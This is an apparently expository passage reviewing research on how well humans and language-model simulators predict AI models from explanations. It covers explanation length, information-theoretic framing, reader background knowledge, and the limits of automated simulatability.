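A longer extract gives people more of the information they need to predict the model, but in Lage and colleagues' experiments with invented rules about aliens, every set of rules contained the full answer, whatever its length. An ideal decoder would have made no mistakes, so the experiments measured only how much harder the extra material made the task for people.

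The sets had 2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion. Other experiments used 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, or repeated each input condition 2 to 5 times. The table shows the estimated effect of adding one more rule, term, new concept or repetition, first for the rules about food and then for those about medicines.

| Addition | Extra time per answer | Change in the odds of a correct answer |
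|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1.0 s, 1.2 s | +1%, +3% |
| One term in the conclusions | 1.6 s, 2.4 s | −11%, −13% |
| One new concept | 5.9 s, 6.0 s | −4%, −4% |
| One repetition of the conditions | 0.9 s, 1.9 s | −5%, +2% |

New concepts slowed people down in both settings. Extra rules and terms had a significant effect on time in only one setting after correction for the number of tests. That setting was food according to the paper's text, but apparently medicines according to its table. Repetition had no significant effect on time.

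Adding terms to the medicine rules came closest to having a significant effect on accuracy, with p = 0.011 before correction. If the effect is real, going from two terms to five would cut the odds of a correct answer by a third, so someone who was right 90% of the time would be right 86% of the time.

The main experiment probably underestimated the loss in accuracy. People could take as long as they liked, and the analysis left out those who failed the practice questions, who might have struggled most with long rules. In pilot studies, asking people to answer quickly or within a time limit made them much less accurate. Those conditions are closer than the main experiment's to the conditions of a loan officer with a queue of applicants.

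In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) varied the number of visual concepts in explanations of an image classifier. The classifier names the type of scene in a photograph, and each explanation is a weighted list of things that might be in the photograph. For example, a bed counts towards "bedroom" and a sofa counts against it. Participants ticked the concepts they could see, saw the resulting scores for four types of scene, and chose the type they thought the classifier had picked. A separate group saw ten example images for each type of scene instead of concepts. The study had 125 participants in all.

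| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With four times as many concepts, people took almost three times as long and overlooked more of what was in the picture, but the share of correct predictions hardly changed. With 25 people in most groups and 50 in the 32-concept group, the standard errors were 3 to 6 points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. For the concept explanations, the researchers also calculated each prediction from the boxes people had ticked, choosing the scene with the highest score. These figures therefore measure how much the ticking errors lowered accuracy.

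Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the correct ticks lead to the classifier's answer. Someone who used the lists perfectly would have scored 100% with any of the three, but people scored about 64%. Using only these images also removed the main advantage of a longer list, which is that it matches the classifier on more images.

The participants then saw how often explanations of each size match the classifier, and chose the size they would prefer. Most often they chose 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% chose 4, the shortest option. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base that limit on people's preferences and difficulty recognising concepts, since prediction accuracy didn't depend on length.

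### Complexity, workload and understanding

Sanneman and colleagues came closest to testing the rate-distortion framing, because they measured complexity and distortion as information theory defines them and varied the two separately.

In their first experiment, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The explanation is a heat map that divides the squares into one to eight regions, each shown in a single colour. In information bottleneck terms, the square is F, its reward is V and its region is Z. The *complexity* I(F;Z) is how much one can learn about the square from its region. It is 0 if the whole grid is one region, and would be 3 bits for eight regions of equal size. The *distortion* is the mean squared error of the best guess at a square's reward from its region alone. Raising β, the penalty on complexity,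 produces fewer regions and usually more distortion.

Maps optimised for the rewards have low distortion whenever they have high complexity, so testing only these maps can't separate the effects of the two. Sanneman and colleagues therefore also made maps optimised for something other than the rewards. For example, a map designed to convey how far across the grid each square lies divides the grid into vertical strips. It can be as complex as a map optimised for the rewards but conveys much less about them. Using three targets at five levels of complexity gave 15 maps for each pattern of rewards.

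Participants used the maps for two tasks. First, they ranked features by reward, and the researchers compared the order of each pair of features with the true ranking. Then they drew the best path they could find, which scored 1 if it was the best possible path and 0 if it was the worst. They also reported their mental workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard set of six questions. The researchers dropped six of the 51 participants for failing attention checks or leaving answers out.

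The second experiment used colours instead of squares. It had 47 participants, two of whom were dropped. The reward depended on the amount of blue in a colour, and people drew a path through a grid of coloured samples. Each experiment had one smooth pattern of rewards, in which neighbours had similar rewards, and one that was not smooth. The table gives rank correlations.

| Rewards | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and path | Complexity and workload |
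|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, stepped | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

Correlations without a note are significant at p < 0.001. When Sanneman and colleagues combined the two patterns and allowed for differences between people, complexity raised workload in both experiments. Each extra bit of complexity added about 34 points to the workload score in the grid experiment and about 39 in the colour experiment. In the grid experiment, the fitted path score was 1.02 − 2.19D, where D is the distortion, so a map with a distortion of 0.2 would give an average score of 0.58.

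In the colour experiment, the path score did not reliably depend on distortion even in the combined data (p = 0.12). Sanneman and colleagues suggest that some people found the best path by luck, even with useless maps. The colour task also had an extra step, because people had to look up each sample on a separate map, whereas the grid's heat map covered the squares they had to cross. An explanation that contains the right information can still be hard to use for the task.

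The correlation of −0.97 is unusually strong for human data. It may partly reflect the maps themselves, because nobody can use a map to rank two squares shown in the same colour. The path scores are better evidence about people, since drawing a good path requires them to work out what the agent should do.

The distortion in this study is the error an ideal reader would make, and the results show that it predicts how well real readers do, at least on the grid. Sanneman and colleagues compared complexity only with workload, so the results don't show how understanding changes with complexity. Their maps also had at most eight regions, which may be too few to overwhelm anyone.

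### Explanations that made people worse

When people work through a whole model by hand, their accuracy falls as the work gets longer. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people small decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, with written steps to follow. Participants calculated the output for one input and then predicted it for a slightly altered one. The researchers counted the operations a computer would need for the same calculation. In their decision tree example, an input that passes through 5 branches takes 17 operations, and one that passes through 10 takes 32.

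People took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations rose. The instructions contained everything they needed, so all the mistakes came from how people followed them. But the longest calculations came from neural networks, which may also be harder to follow for reasons other than length.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides a cleaner comparison. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The first had 1,250 people, most of whom guessed what price a model would predict for each of several New York flats. The model used either two features of the flat or all eight, and people saw either its full formula or none of it. Everyone saw the same flats with all eight features listed, and the two models gave the same predictions for them, so only the explanation changed.

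The people who saw the two-feature formula made the best guesses. Those who saw the eight-feature formula could have worked out every prediction with a calculator, but their guesses were the furthest from the model's, further even than those of people who saw no formula for the same model. The second experiment, which used lower prices, had the same result. This is the most direct evidence that extra detail can increase people's errors, but it comes from an unplanned analysis.

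People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the model when it priced two unusual flats, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. In a later experiment, this difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out what was odd about the flats, which suggests that the formulas had distracted people from this.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which explanations would do harm. They define the effect of an explanation as people's accuracy after studying it minus their accuracy after learning without it, and call the explanation harmful if the result is negative. They propose that an explanation helps only within a *cognitive window*, which has two limits.

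The first limit is on how complicated the rules are to learn. Ai and colleagues count how many different programs someone could write with the same number of clauses, from m rule templates and p basic predicates, with at most j conditions in each clause:

$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

In the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so there are $2^{5n}$ possible programs of n clauses, and picking one out takes 5 bits per clause. The second limit is that following the rules must take less mental effort than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game, where effort is the number of symbols someone has to keep track of.

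To test this, they disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, so that people wouldn't recognise it. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. In training, participants chose between two moves and then saw which was right. Half also saw an explanation in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. The main analysis covers 58 online workers whose scores beforehand were middling, 29 in each group.

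| Position | What the explanation offers | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Tells people to make the winning move, which saves no effort | None found |
| Win in two moves | Tells people to make two pairs while the opponent has none, which saves looking ahead | Better than without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Takes seven clauses, or 35 bits | Worse after explanations (p = 0.005) |

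These results fit the proposal but are only a loose test of it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on complexity from the same experiment, by asking people to describe their strategies, so the limit would need to be tested on a new game with new people. The online workers rarely described more than the equivalent of two clauses (10 bits), and a group of students rarely more than four (20 bits). The student group was also too small to confirm the effects, with two people in one condition and seven in the other. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect.

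Participants were also trying to win, not to predict the program. As with the film reviews, both goals lead to the same choices because the program's moves are correct.

### Why human errors can rise with length

Suppose someone adds 50 words to a 100-word explanation. An ideal decoder would ignore any that didn't help, but a person doesn't know which words to ignore. The extra words take time and attention, make earlier points harder to remember, and may mislead the reader.

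A simple model shows how these costs can outweigh the benefits. Suppose that each rule in an explanation brings a perfect reader closer to the target model, but that a real reader has a small chance of misreading or forgetting each rule. If that happens even once, the reader can only guess between "approve" and "refuse". With k rules, a slip rate of s and an error of e(k) for the perfect reader, the real reader's error is

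$$(1-s)^k\,e(k)+\tfrac12\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

The errors in the second column below are invented, and the rest follow from the formula.

| Rules | Perfect reader | Slips on 1% of rules | Slips on 5% of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| 4 | 12% | 13% | 19% |
| 8 | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| 16 | 3% | 10% | 29% |

The perfect reader's errors keep falling as the explanation gets longer. Of the lengths in the table, the careful reader does best with eight rules and the careless reader with four. The careless reader does almost as badly with 16 rules as with one. If half of all readers are careful and half careless, the average error is lowest with eight rules, although the careless half would do better with four.

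The formula assumes that readers need every rule. Lage and colleagues' participants could skip the rules that didn't apply, which may be another reason extra rules didn't reduce their accuracy.

Human errors rise with length only if explanations must be a fixed length. If 150 words is a *maximum*, the writer can still send the 100-word version, so raising the limit never raises the lowest error that a permitted explanation can achieve. R(D) never rises as D increases for the same reason. But the writer has to test the explanations on people to know that the shorter version is better.

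A rate-distortion curve calculated from human errors can also hide the rise, because it shows the best possible trade-off and can never turn upward, whatever people do. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, derived such curves for people and 18 neural networks from the mistakes they made when sorting distorted images into 16 categories. They used the mistakes to estimate how serious each kind of confusion is, then calculated the curves from those estimates. The human curves describe the kinds of mistakes people make when they look at images, not how they respond to longer explanations.

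### Comparing two methods whose curves cross

To measure a human curve for the bank's model, researchers would first choose one set of loan applications for all the tests. They would then write explanations of several fixed lengths and give each length to a separate group of officers, because officers who had already read a short version would remember it when they used a longer one. Another group would get no explanation. Everyone would have the same time limit, or the researchers would report the time taken alongside the errors.

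Suppose that method A lists the model's most important rules, while method B explains how the factors combine. These error rates are invented:

| Words | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | 30% | 37% |
| 50 | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 23% | 24% |
| 200 | 24% | 18% |
| 400 | 29% | 20% |

Method A is better by 6 points with 50-word explanations, and method B is better by 6 points with 200-word ones, so two studies that each tested only one of these lengths would reach opposite conclusions. The curves cross just above 100 words, so the choice of method depends on how much the officers have time to read. Averaging over the five lengths above zero gives 26.2% for A and 26.0% for B, which hides these differences, as a BD-rate can when two codecs' curves cross.

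Readers can also use the table to estimate how many words an explanation needs to reach a given error rate. With straight lines drawn between the points, method A reaches an error rate of 25% at 50 words and method B at about 93. Method A doesn't reach 20% at any length tested. Method B reaches it at about 167 words and again at 400, where its error rate is rising, so the shorter length is better.

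Measuring curves like these takes many participants. If accuracy varies as much as it did with the best explanations in Baer and colleagues' study (a standard deviation of 24 points), a study needs about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. The table has 11 groups, counting the one without explanations once, so measuring them all would take about 2,750 people.

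This may be why recent studies that both vary length and measure people's predictions are so hard to find. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) varies the length of explanations of schedules that several software agents have agreed on. Most participants favoured an explanation that cited two of the agents' preferences over a longer one, especially when the longer one cited four rather than three, but they didn't have to predict anything. Hong and Roth's 2026 study measured people's predictions but left the length of GPT-4's explanations as it was. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests explanations limited to 15, 30 and 60 words, but with a machine judge instead of people.

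## What the reader already knows

In the invented comparison of methods A and B, officers who got no explanation mispredicted 40% of the model's decisions. An officer with twenty years at the bank might mispredict only 10% without one, and she would already know much of what an explanation written for newcomers contains. Information theory has exact results on how much a message can be shortened when the decoder already has some information, called *side information*. A loan officer's side information includes the application as well as her experience.

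### Correcting a good guess

The bank's model approves half of all applicants, so a colleague with no other information needs 1,000 bits to reproduce 1,000 decisions exactly. If she first guesses every decision and 90% of her guesses match the model, with the errors scattered independently, each guess has a 10% chance of being wrong. The uncertainty left in each decision is then H(0.1), or 0.469 bits, so she needs only 469 bits for all 1,000.

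If she can tolerate some errors, the *conditional rate-distortion function* takes the place of R(D). With S for the side information, Sechelea, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Binary Rate Distortion With Side Information*, write it as

$$R_{X|S}(D)=\min_{p(y|x,s)\,:\;E[d(X,Y)]\le D} I(X;Y|S)$$

This is Shannon's formula, except that the mutual information now includes only what someone who already knows S would learn about X from Y. For the colleague, the formula gives H(0.1) − H(D), which reaches zero at 10% error because she already guesses wrong only 10% of the time.

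The formula assumes that the clerk can see the guesses, which someone writing an explanation usually can't. For exact reproduction this turns out not to matter. David Slepian and Jack Wolf proved in 1973 that, on long lists, a sender who can't see the side information needs no more bits than one who can. A small case shows how this is possible. Suppose the colleague has guessed seven decisions and is wrong about one at most. The clerk numbers the decisions and sends three bits, each of which gives whether the number of approvals in one group is odd or even:

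- decisions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- decisions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- decisions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The colleague counts the approvals among her own guesses in the same way. She scores 1 if her result for the first group differs from the clerk's bit, 2 if the second differs and 4 if the third differs. The total is the number of the wrong guess. For example, if she is wrong about decision 6, her results for the second and third groups differ from the clerk's, and 2 + 4 = 6. The clerk knows that at most one guess was wrong, but not which one.

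When some errors are acceptable, a clerk who can't see the guesses usually has to send a few extra bits. Aaron Wyner and Jacob Ziv showed in 1976 that the exact rate is the minimum of I(X;U|S), where the clerk makes the message U from the model's decisions alone and the colleague works out her list from U and S. The table gives the number of bits for 1,000 decisions.

| Errors allowed | Colleague has no guesses | Clerk sees her guesses | Clerk can't see them |
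|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 469 | 469 |
| 5% | 714 | 183 | 229 |
| 10% | 531 | 0 | 0 |

At 5%, the clerk who can't see the guesses could do almost as well by correcting half the list exactly, which takes 235 bits, and leaving the colleague's guesses in the other half. Sechelea et al. calculate that, for a model that approves half of all applicants, not seeing the guesses never adds more than 0.077 bits per decision. It adds nothing if the colleague errs in only one direction, for example if she sometimes expects a refusal when the model approves but never expects an approval when it refuses.

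Independent errors are the worst case, and a real officer's errors probably follow a pattern. Suppose all 100 of her errors come from expecting the model to refuse self-employed applicants, when it always approves them. The clerk can then correct every error with five words, "the model approves the self-employed." To do this, the clerk needs to know what the officer believes about self-employed applicants, but not her guess on each application.

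### Concepts that readers already have

An explanation can rely mostly on concepts the reader already has. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. They assigned each person to one algorithm, with about 50 people per algorithm.

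Participants first studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with posts the algorithm ranked very high at the top and posts it ranked very low at the bottom. The feed began with 12 posts, and they could add more. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then saw pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback on the first 10 pairs but not on the 30 test pairs that followed.

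The researchers proposed that people can predict an algorithm only if its concept meets three conditions. It must be *available*, meaning that it comes readily to mind in that setting; *compact*, meaning that people treat it as one idea; and *aligned*, meaning that the algorithm applies it as they would. Five algorithms met all three conditions and the other 20 failed at least one. Some examples:

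| Algorithm | What it ranks first | Conditions it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | Posts with the most likes | None |
| Severe toxicity | Posts that a deep learning model rates as most toxic | None |
| Writing quality | Posts that GPT-4o rates as best written | None |
| First-person pronouns | Posts with the most words like "I" and "we" | Available |
| Engagement ratio | Highest value of likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Compact |
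| Noisy likes | Posts with the most likes, after some random swaps | Aligned |

People were right 85% of the time about algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time about the rest. Guessing would give 50%. The lowest score for an algorithm that met all three was 79.6%, and the highest for any other was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two conditions didn't significantly improve scores.

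Participants also described in their own words what they thought the algorithm did. Those whose description fully matched it predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong. So people could apply the right concept once they had it, but had trouble finding it. Only 133 people gave a description that matched fully or closely, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that met every condition. Many of the others relied on what they expected of social media. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, replies and views, 44% thought it used them.

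The size of a model is therefore a poor guide to the length of its explanation. GPT-4o is an enormous network, but for someone who knows what good writing looks like, the word "quality" almost fully explains how it ranked these posts. The engagement ratio is one line of arithmetic, but no everyday word describes it, so an explanation has to include the formula and the reader has to calculate with it.

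The experiment supports the first half of this contrast better than the second, because participants learned from examples and never read an explanation. Hardly anyone worked out that an algorithm was counting pronouns or commas, but telling them "most commas first" would probably have been enough, given how well people applied concepts they had identified. So an algorithm that uses an unavailable concept can still have a very short explanation. Algorithms that fail on compactness, which Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring by description length, are more likely to lack one.

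The test was also fairly easy. Each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, so a rough idea of the concept was often enough, and closer pairs would presumably have lowered the 85%. On such pairs, ranking by replies, retweets or views always agreed with ranking by likes. One person reached 87% on the engagement ratio mostly by choosing the shorter post. The researchers also decided themselves which conditions each algorithm met. The alignment condition nearly assumes the result, since people who think of a concept can predict an algorithm that applies it as they do. It is more informative that people did think of "toxic" or "factual" after a minute or so with a feed.

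### Misjudging the reader

The three-bit message about seven decisions works only if the clerk is right that the colleague has guessed at most one of them wrong. If the colleague is wrong about decisions 1 and 2, her guesses disagree with the clerk's bits for the first and second groups. The total is 3, so she changes her guess on decision 3, which was correct, and now has three errors instead of two. The same thing happens with any two errors, and a colleague who is right 90% of the time makes two or more errors in about 15% of sets of seven decisions. A message can therefore leave readers worse off than no message if its writer overestimates how much they already know.

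Underestimating what the reader knows only makes the explanation longer than necessary. If the clerk assumes that a colleague is right 80% of the time, but the colleague is right more often than that, the message takes 722 bits when 469 would have been enough.

Ordinary compression is especially fragile when the writer and reader have different expectations. *Compression without a common prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) describes the shortest possible code for two people who agree on how likely every message is. They number the messages from most to least likely, and the sender sends only the number. If their estimates differ even slightly, every message may come out wrong. Similarly, a clerk who writes "refused for the usual reason", meaning debts, will mislead an officer who thinks first of income.

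Juba and colleagues designed a code that tolerates such differences. It assumes that the reader's probability for each message, Q(m), is within a factor α of the writer's, P(m):

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}P(m)\le Q(m)\le \alpha P(m)$$

The two share a dictionary in which each expression has several possible meanings, and the reader picks the meaning she finds most likely. The writer uses the shortest expression whose intended meaning is, by the writer's own estimate, more than α² times as likely as any other meaning it could have. One factor of α allows for a reader who finds the intended meaning less likely than the writer does, and the other for a reader who finds a rival meaning more likely. The average length is at most

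$$H(P)+2\log_2\alpha+2$$

With α = 16, a message takes up to 10 bits more than the entropy. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) proves that nearly all of the 2 log₂ α extra bits are unavoidable in the worst case if the reader must never misunderstand. If she may misunderstand one message in ten, log₂ α + log₂ 10 + 1 extra bits are enough, or 8.3 in this example. If she can tell the writer to stop, the extra length falls to roughly log₂ α bits or less, about 4 here.

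Over a long message, 2 log₂ α can grow well beyond a few bits because disagreements multiply. If two people's probabilities can differ by a factor of 2 for each of 20 independent statements, they can differ by a factor of 2²⁰ for the whole set. Then α is 2²⁰, and 2 log₂ α is 40 bits.

The writer also has to know α, and there is no obvious way to measure it for loan officers. Juba and colleagues interpret α as the breadth of the audience. An author writing for colleagues in the same field can assume a smaller α than one writing for several fields, and so can be briefer. For computers that can check whether a document arrived intact, they suggest trying a small α first and sending a longer message if that fails. The bank could similarly give an officer a short explanation, test her on a few applications and add detail where she makes mistakes.

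### Saying what the reader would not have guessed

Readers also draw conclusions from what a writer leaves out. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners assume a speaker is being brief and as informative as necessary, and work out the meaning accordingly. Juba and colleagues give the example "You may step forward when your number is called", which people take to mean that they may not step forward earlier. An applicant whose refusal letter mentions only her debts will probably conclude that the rest of her application was fine. But if the software that wrote the letter prints only the largest factor, she may be wrong.

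The Rational Speech Act framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this kind of reasoning into a calculation. As *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) sets it out, a speaker who wants to convey meaning m favours wordings w with a high value of

$$\log L(m|w)-\kappa(w)$$

where L(m|w) is the probability that the listener gives to m after hearing w, and κ(w) is the cost of saying w. The first term is the listener's log loss with the sign reversed, so the speaker is trading the listener's error against the length of the message. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) makes the connection to rate-distortion theory explicit.

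*Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL*, an undated essay, applies the framework to explanations of AI models. It starts from Bayes' rule for a reader who sees an input x and an explanation e and predicts the output y:

$$P(y|x,e)=\frac{P(e|x,y)}{P(e|x)}\,P(y|x)$$

Suppose an officer thinks an applicant is as likely to be refused as approved. If the bank's software mentions a short credit history equally often for refused and approved applicants like this one, her estimate of refusal stays at 50% when she sees it mentioned. If the software mentions postcode for 30% of those refused and 5% of those approved, a mention of postcode raises her estimate to 86%. The essay proposes, but does not test, training an explainer to choose whatever most improves the reader's prediction, which means leaving out what the reader would have predicted anyway.

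Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, put the reader's knowledge into the definition of a good explanation. They represent what a user understands about a case by a summary u, such as her own rough prediction. The effect of an explanation e on her uncertainty about the model's prediction ŷ is then

$$I(e;\hat y\,|\,u)$$

and the best explanation is the one that makes this largest, within a set of permitted explanations. In their main example, an explanation may point out the values of only a few features.

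Suppose the bank's model scores an applicant by adding 3 times her debts, 2 times her income and 1 times the age of her account, with suitable signs. The three features are independent, are on the same scale and follow bell curves. One reader is a newcomer who knows nothing about the applicant, and the other is an officer who has already taken her debts into account. The table shows how many bits of information each reader would gain from learning one feature.

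| Feature in the explanation | Newcomer | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.74 | 0 |
| Income | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Age of account | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The newcomer should hear about debts and the officer about income. LIME would put debts first for both.

Jung and Nardelli find such explanations by asking the user for her summary of many cases, then using regression to find the few features that, combined with her summary, best predict the model's output. Researchers who measure a no-explanation baseline already collect similar data, but normally use it only to calculate how much an explanation improves prediction. Jung and Nardelli demonstrated the method on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, predicting one pixel's brightness from its neighbours. They used the neighbours' average brightness in place of a user's knowledge, so no human readers took part.

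Their definition covers what a reader knows about the case but not how well she can read the explanation. They point out that a linear regression with few features may be clear to someone with university training in machine learning and a black box to someone without it. Yet the mutual information is the same for both readers if their summaries are the same, because it measures what an ideal reader could extract. The definition can reflect the difference between them only through the set of permitted explanations, which somebody has to choose separately for each audience.

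### The same text on different curves

A simulatability score therefore belongs to an explanation and a population of readers together. Suppose the bank tests two explanations, a 30-word one that uses trade terms and a 200-word one that defines them. These error rates are invented:

| Readers | No explanation | 30 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Experienced officers | 15% | 8% | 9% |

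The short text is slightly better than the long one for officers but almost useless to newcomers, so a study's result depends on how many of each it recruits. Averaged over both groups, the long text has the lower error unless officers make up more than 94% of the readers. Hase and Bansal tested undergraduates, while Colin and colleagues tested people they recruited online, so their scores would be hard to compare even if both had explained the same model.

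It is less clear how much real experts and novices differ in this way. Popowski and colleagues expect compactness to depend on training. For example, a physician may see a cluster of symptoms as one disease, and a lawyer who specialises in free speech may have a single concept of what American hate speech law permits. To support this, they cite a 1973 study in which strong chess players were better than novices at reconstructing positions they had seen briefly. The study is good evidence that experts have larger chunks, but the players weren't predicting a model from an explanation. Popowski and colleagues sampled the general public and gave each algorithm a single classification for all participants, so their own results don't separate experts from novices.

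In Ai and colleagues' island game, the few students who played described longer strategies than the online workers did, so a rule that suits the students might overload the online workers. But the groups may have differed in motivation as much as in ability.

Readers also learn about the model as they read explanations of it. An officer who has read fifty explanations can predict many of the model's decisions without another, so the next explanation will have a smaller measured benefit than it would have had on her first day, even if it is just as good. A language model used as a reader may also predict the target model from information it already has instead of from the explanation.

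## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

Measuring the curves of two explanation methods for the bank's model would take about 2,750 people. A language model can read the same explanations and do the same prediction task for a few dollars. Researchers call a language model in this role a *simulator*. It makes large comparisons practical, but its accuracy is useful only if it reflects how well people would predict the bank's model.

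### The procedure

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used simulators to compare explanations of text classifiers. The classifiers sorted biographies by profession, tweets by emotion, and film reviews into positive and negative. Each explanation listed *concepts*, which are patterns in a classifier's internal activity that make particular answers more or less likely. In the simplest version, each concept appeared as the five words that activated it most strongly.

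A prompt to the simulator can contain:

- a description of the task and its classes, with or without the concepts that matter for each class
- 20 texts with the target model's answers, with or without the concepts behind each answer
- 20 new texts, for which the simulator has to predict the target model's answers

The new texts never come with explanations. The baseline for each prompt with explanations is the same prompt without them.

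Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator to test 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and prompt. This took roughly 490,000 predictions, 20 per combination, and cost about $7. The researchers ranked the methods by how often each beat the others under the same conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a classifier's activity as a sum of concepts with no negative amounts, ranked first. Giving no explanation ranked fifth of seven, ahead of concepts from two standard statistical methods, PCA and SVD. Two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, produced nearly the same ranking.

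The choice of simulator seems to affect the measured benefit of each method more than the methods' ranking. Hong and Roth measured the 24-point gain from Llama's step-by-step reasoning with GPT-5-mini as the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain was 18 points, but the reasoning still beat the other kinds of explanation.

Agreement among simulators doesn't show that they resemble people, because they may all take the same shortcut. ConSim's results suggest that one shortcut is relying on the class names. When the prompts used the real names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. They clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".

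### Simulators that already know the task

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 follow-up with the same first author, examines this shortcut. It repeats the ConSim procedure on six datasets with newer simulators and adds two other kinds of explanation. *Attributions* list the words that most influenced a decision, and *rationales* are justifications that a language model writes.

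As in Hase and Bansal's study, the target model was right about half of the test items and wrong about the other half. Let a be the share of the target model's right answers that the simulator matches, and b the share of its errors that the simulator matches. The simulator's score is then

$$\frac{a+b}{2}$$

A simulator that always gives the true label has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0.5. On several datasets, the simulators scored above 0.7 when the prompt contained only the task description and class names, without examples or explanations. Since a can't exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires b to be at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which means the simulator gave the same wrong answer as the target model on at least 40% of the target model's errors. If it matched only 90% of the right answers, it must have matched at least half of the errors.

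The likely reason is that different classifiers get the same texts wrong. For example, the simulator and the target model may both label the biography of a surgeon who mostly teaches as a professor's. Balancing the test items therefore removes the advantage of classifying texts correctly, but the simulator still benefits from making the same mistakes as the target model. In the previous section's terms, the simulator has side information about the target model before it receives an explanation.

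Explanations raised the simulators' scores only slightly. For three of the four simulators, average scores were between 0.64 and 0.68 with or without explanations, and concepts generally added one to three points. The table shows which differences from the matching prompts were statistically significant. The researchers tested concepts in three types of prompt and the other explanations in one.

| Simulator | Concepts | Attributions | Rationales |
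|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Better in all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two | Worse | Worse |

The content of the explanations also mattered surprisingly little. For classifiers of medical biographies, one method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs against "dentist". Both methods averaged 0.712 on these biographies.

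On one set of film reviews, the simulators were plainly labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the target model's labels. Without examples to learn from, all four gave the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the target model on only 45% to 53% of the reviews. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered the scores.

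These results may mean that the simulators ignored useful explanations, or that the explanations contained little the simulators didn't already know. The study can't fully separate these two possibilities. Explanations helped most clearly when the target model had to sort comments into similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators knew less about the answers there, so explanations could help them more.

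Hiding the class names, as ConSim did, creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. The follow-up showed this with a deliberately empty explanation whose only concepts are the classes themselves. With real class names, it says only that the model answers "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon", and it scored about the same as no explanation. When the names were hidden, it revealed that "Class_0" means "surgeon", so the simulator could use its knowledge of surgeons. It then scored 2 points higher than the best real method and 14 points higher than no explanation. Hiding the class names in the explanations as well wouldn't fully solve the problem, because synonyms can reveal them.

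*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* makes these recommendations:

- Include extra cases that the target model gets wrong.
- Include an explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real methods beat it.
- Use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test with enough different samples of texts, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
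- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from what it learned in training.

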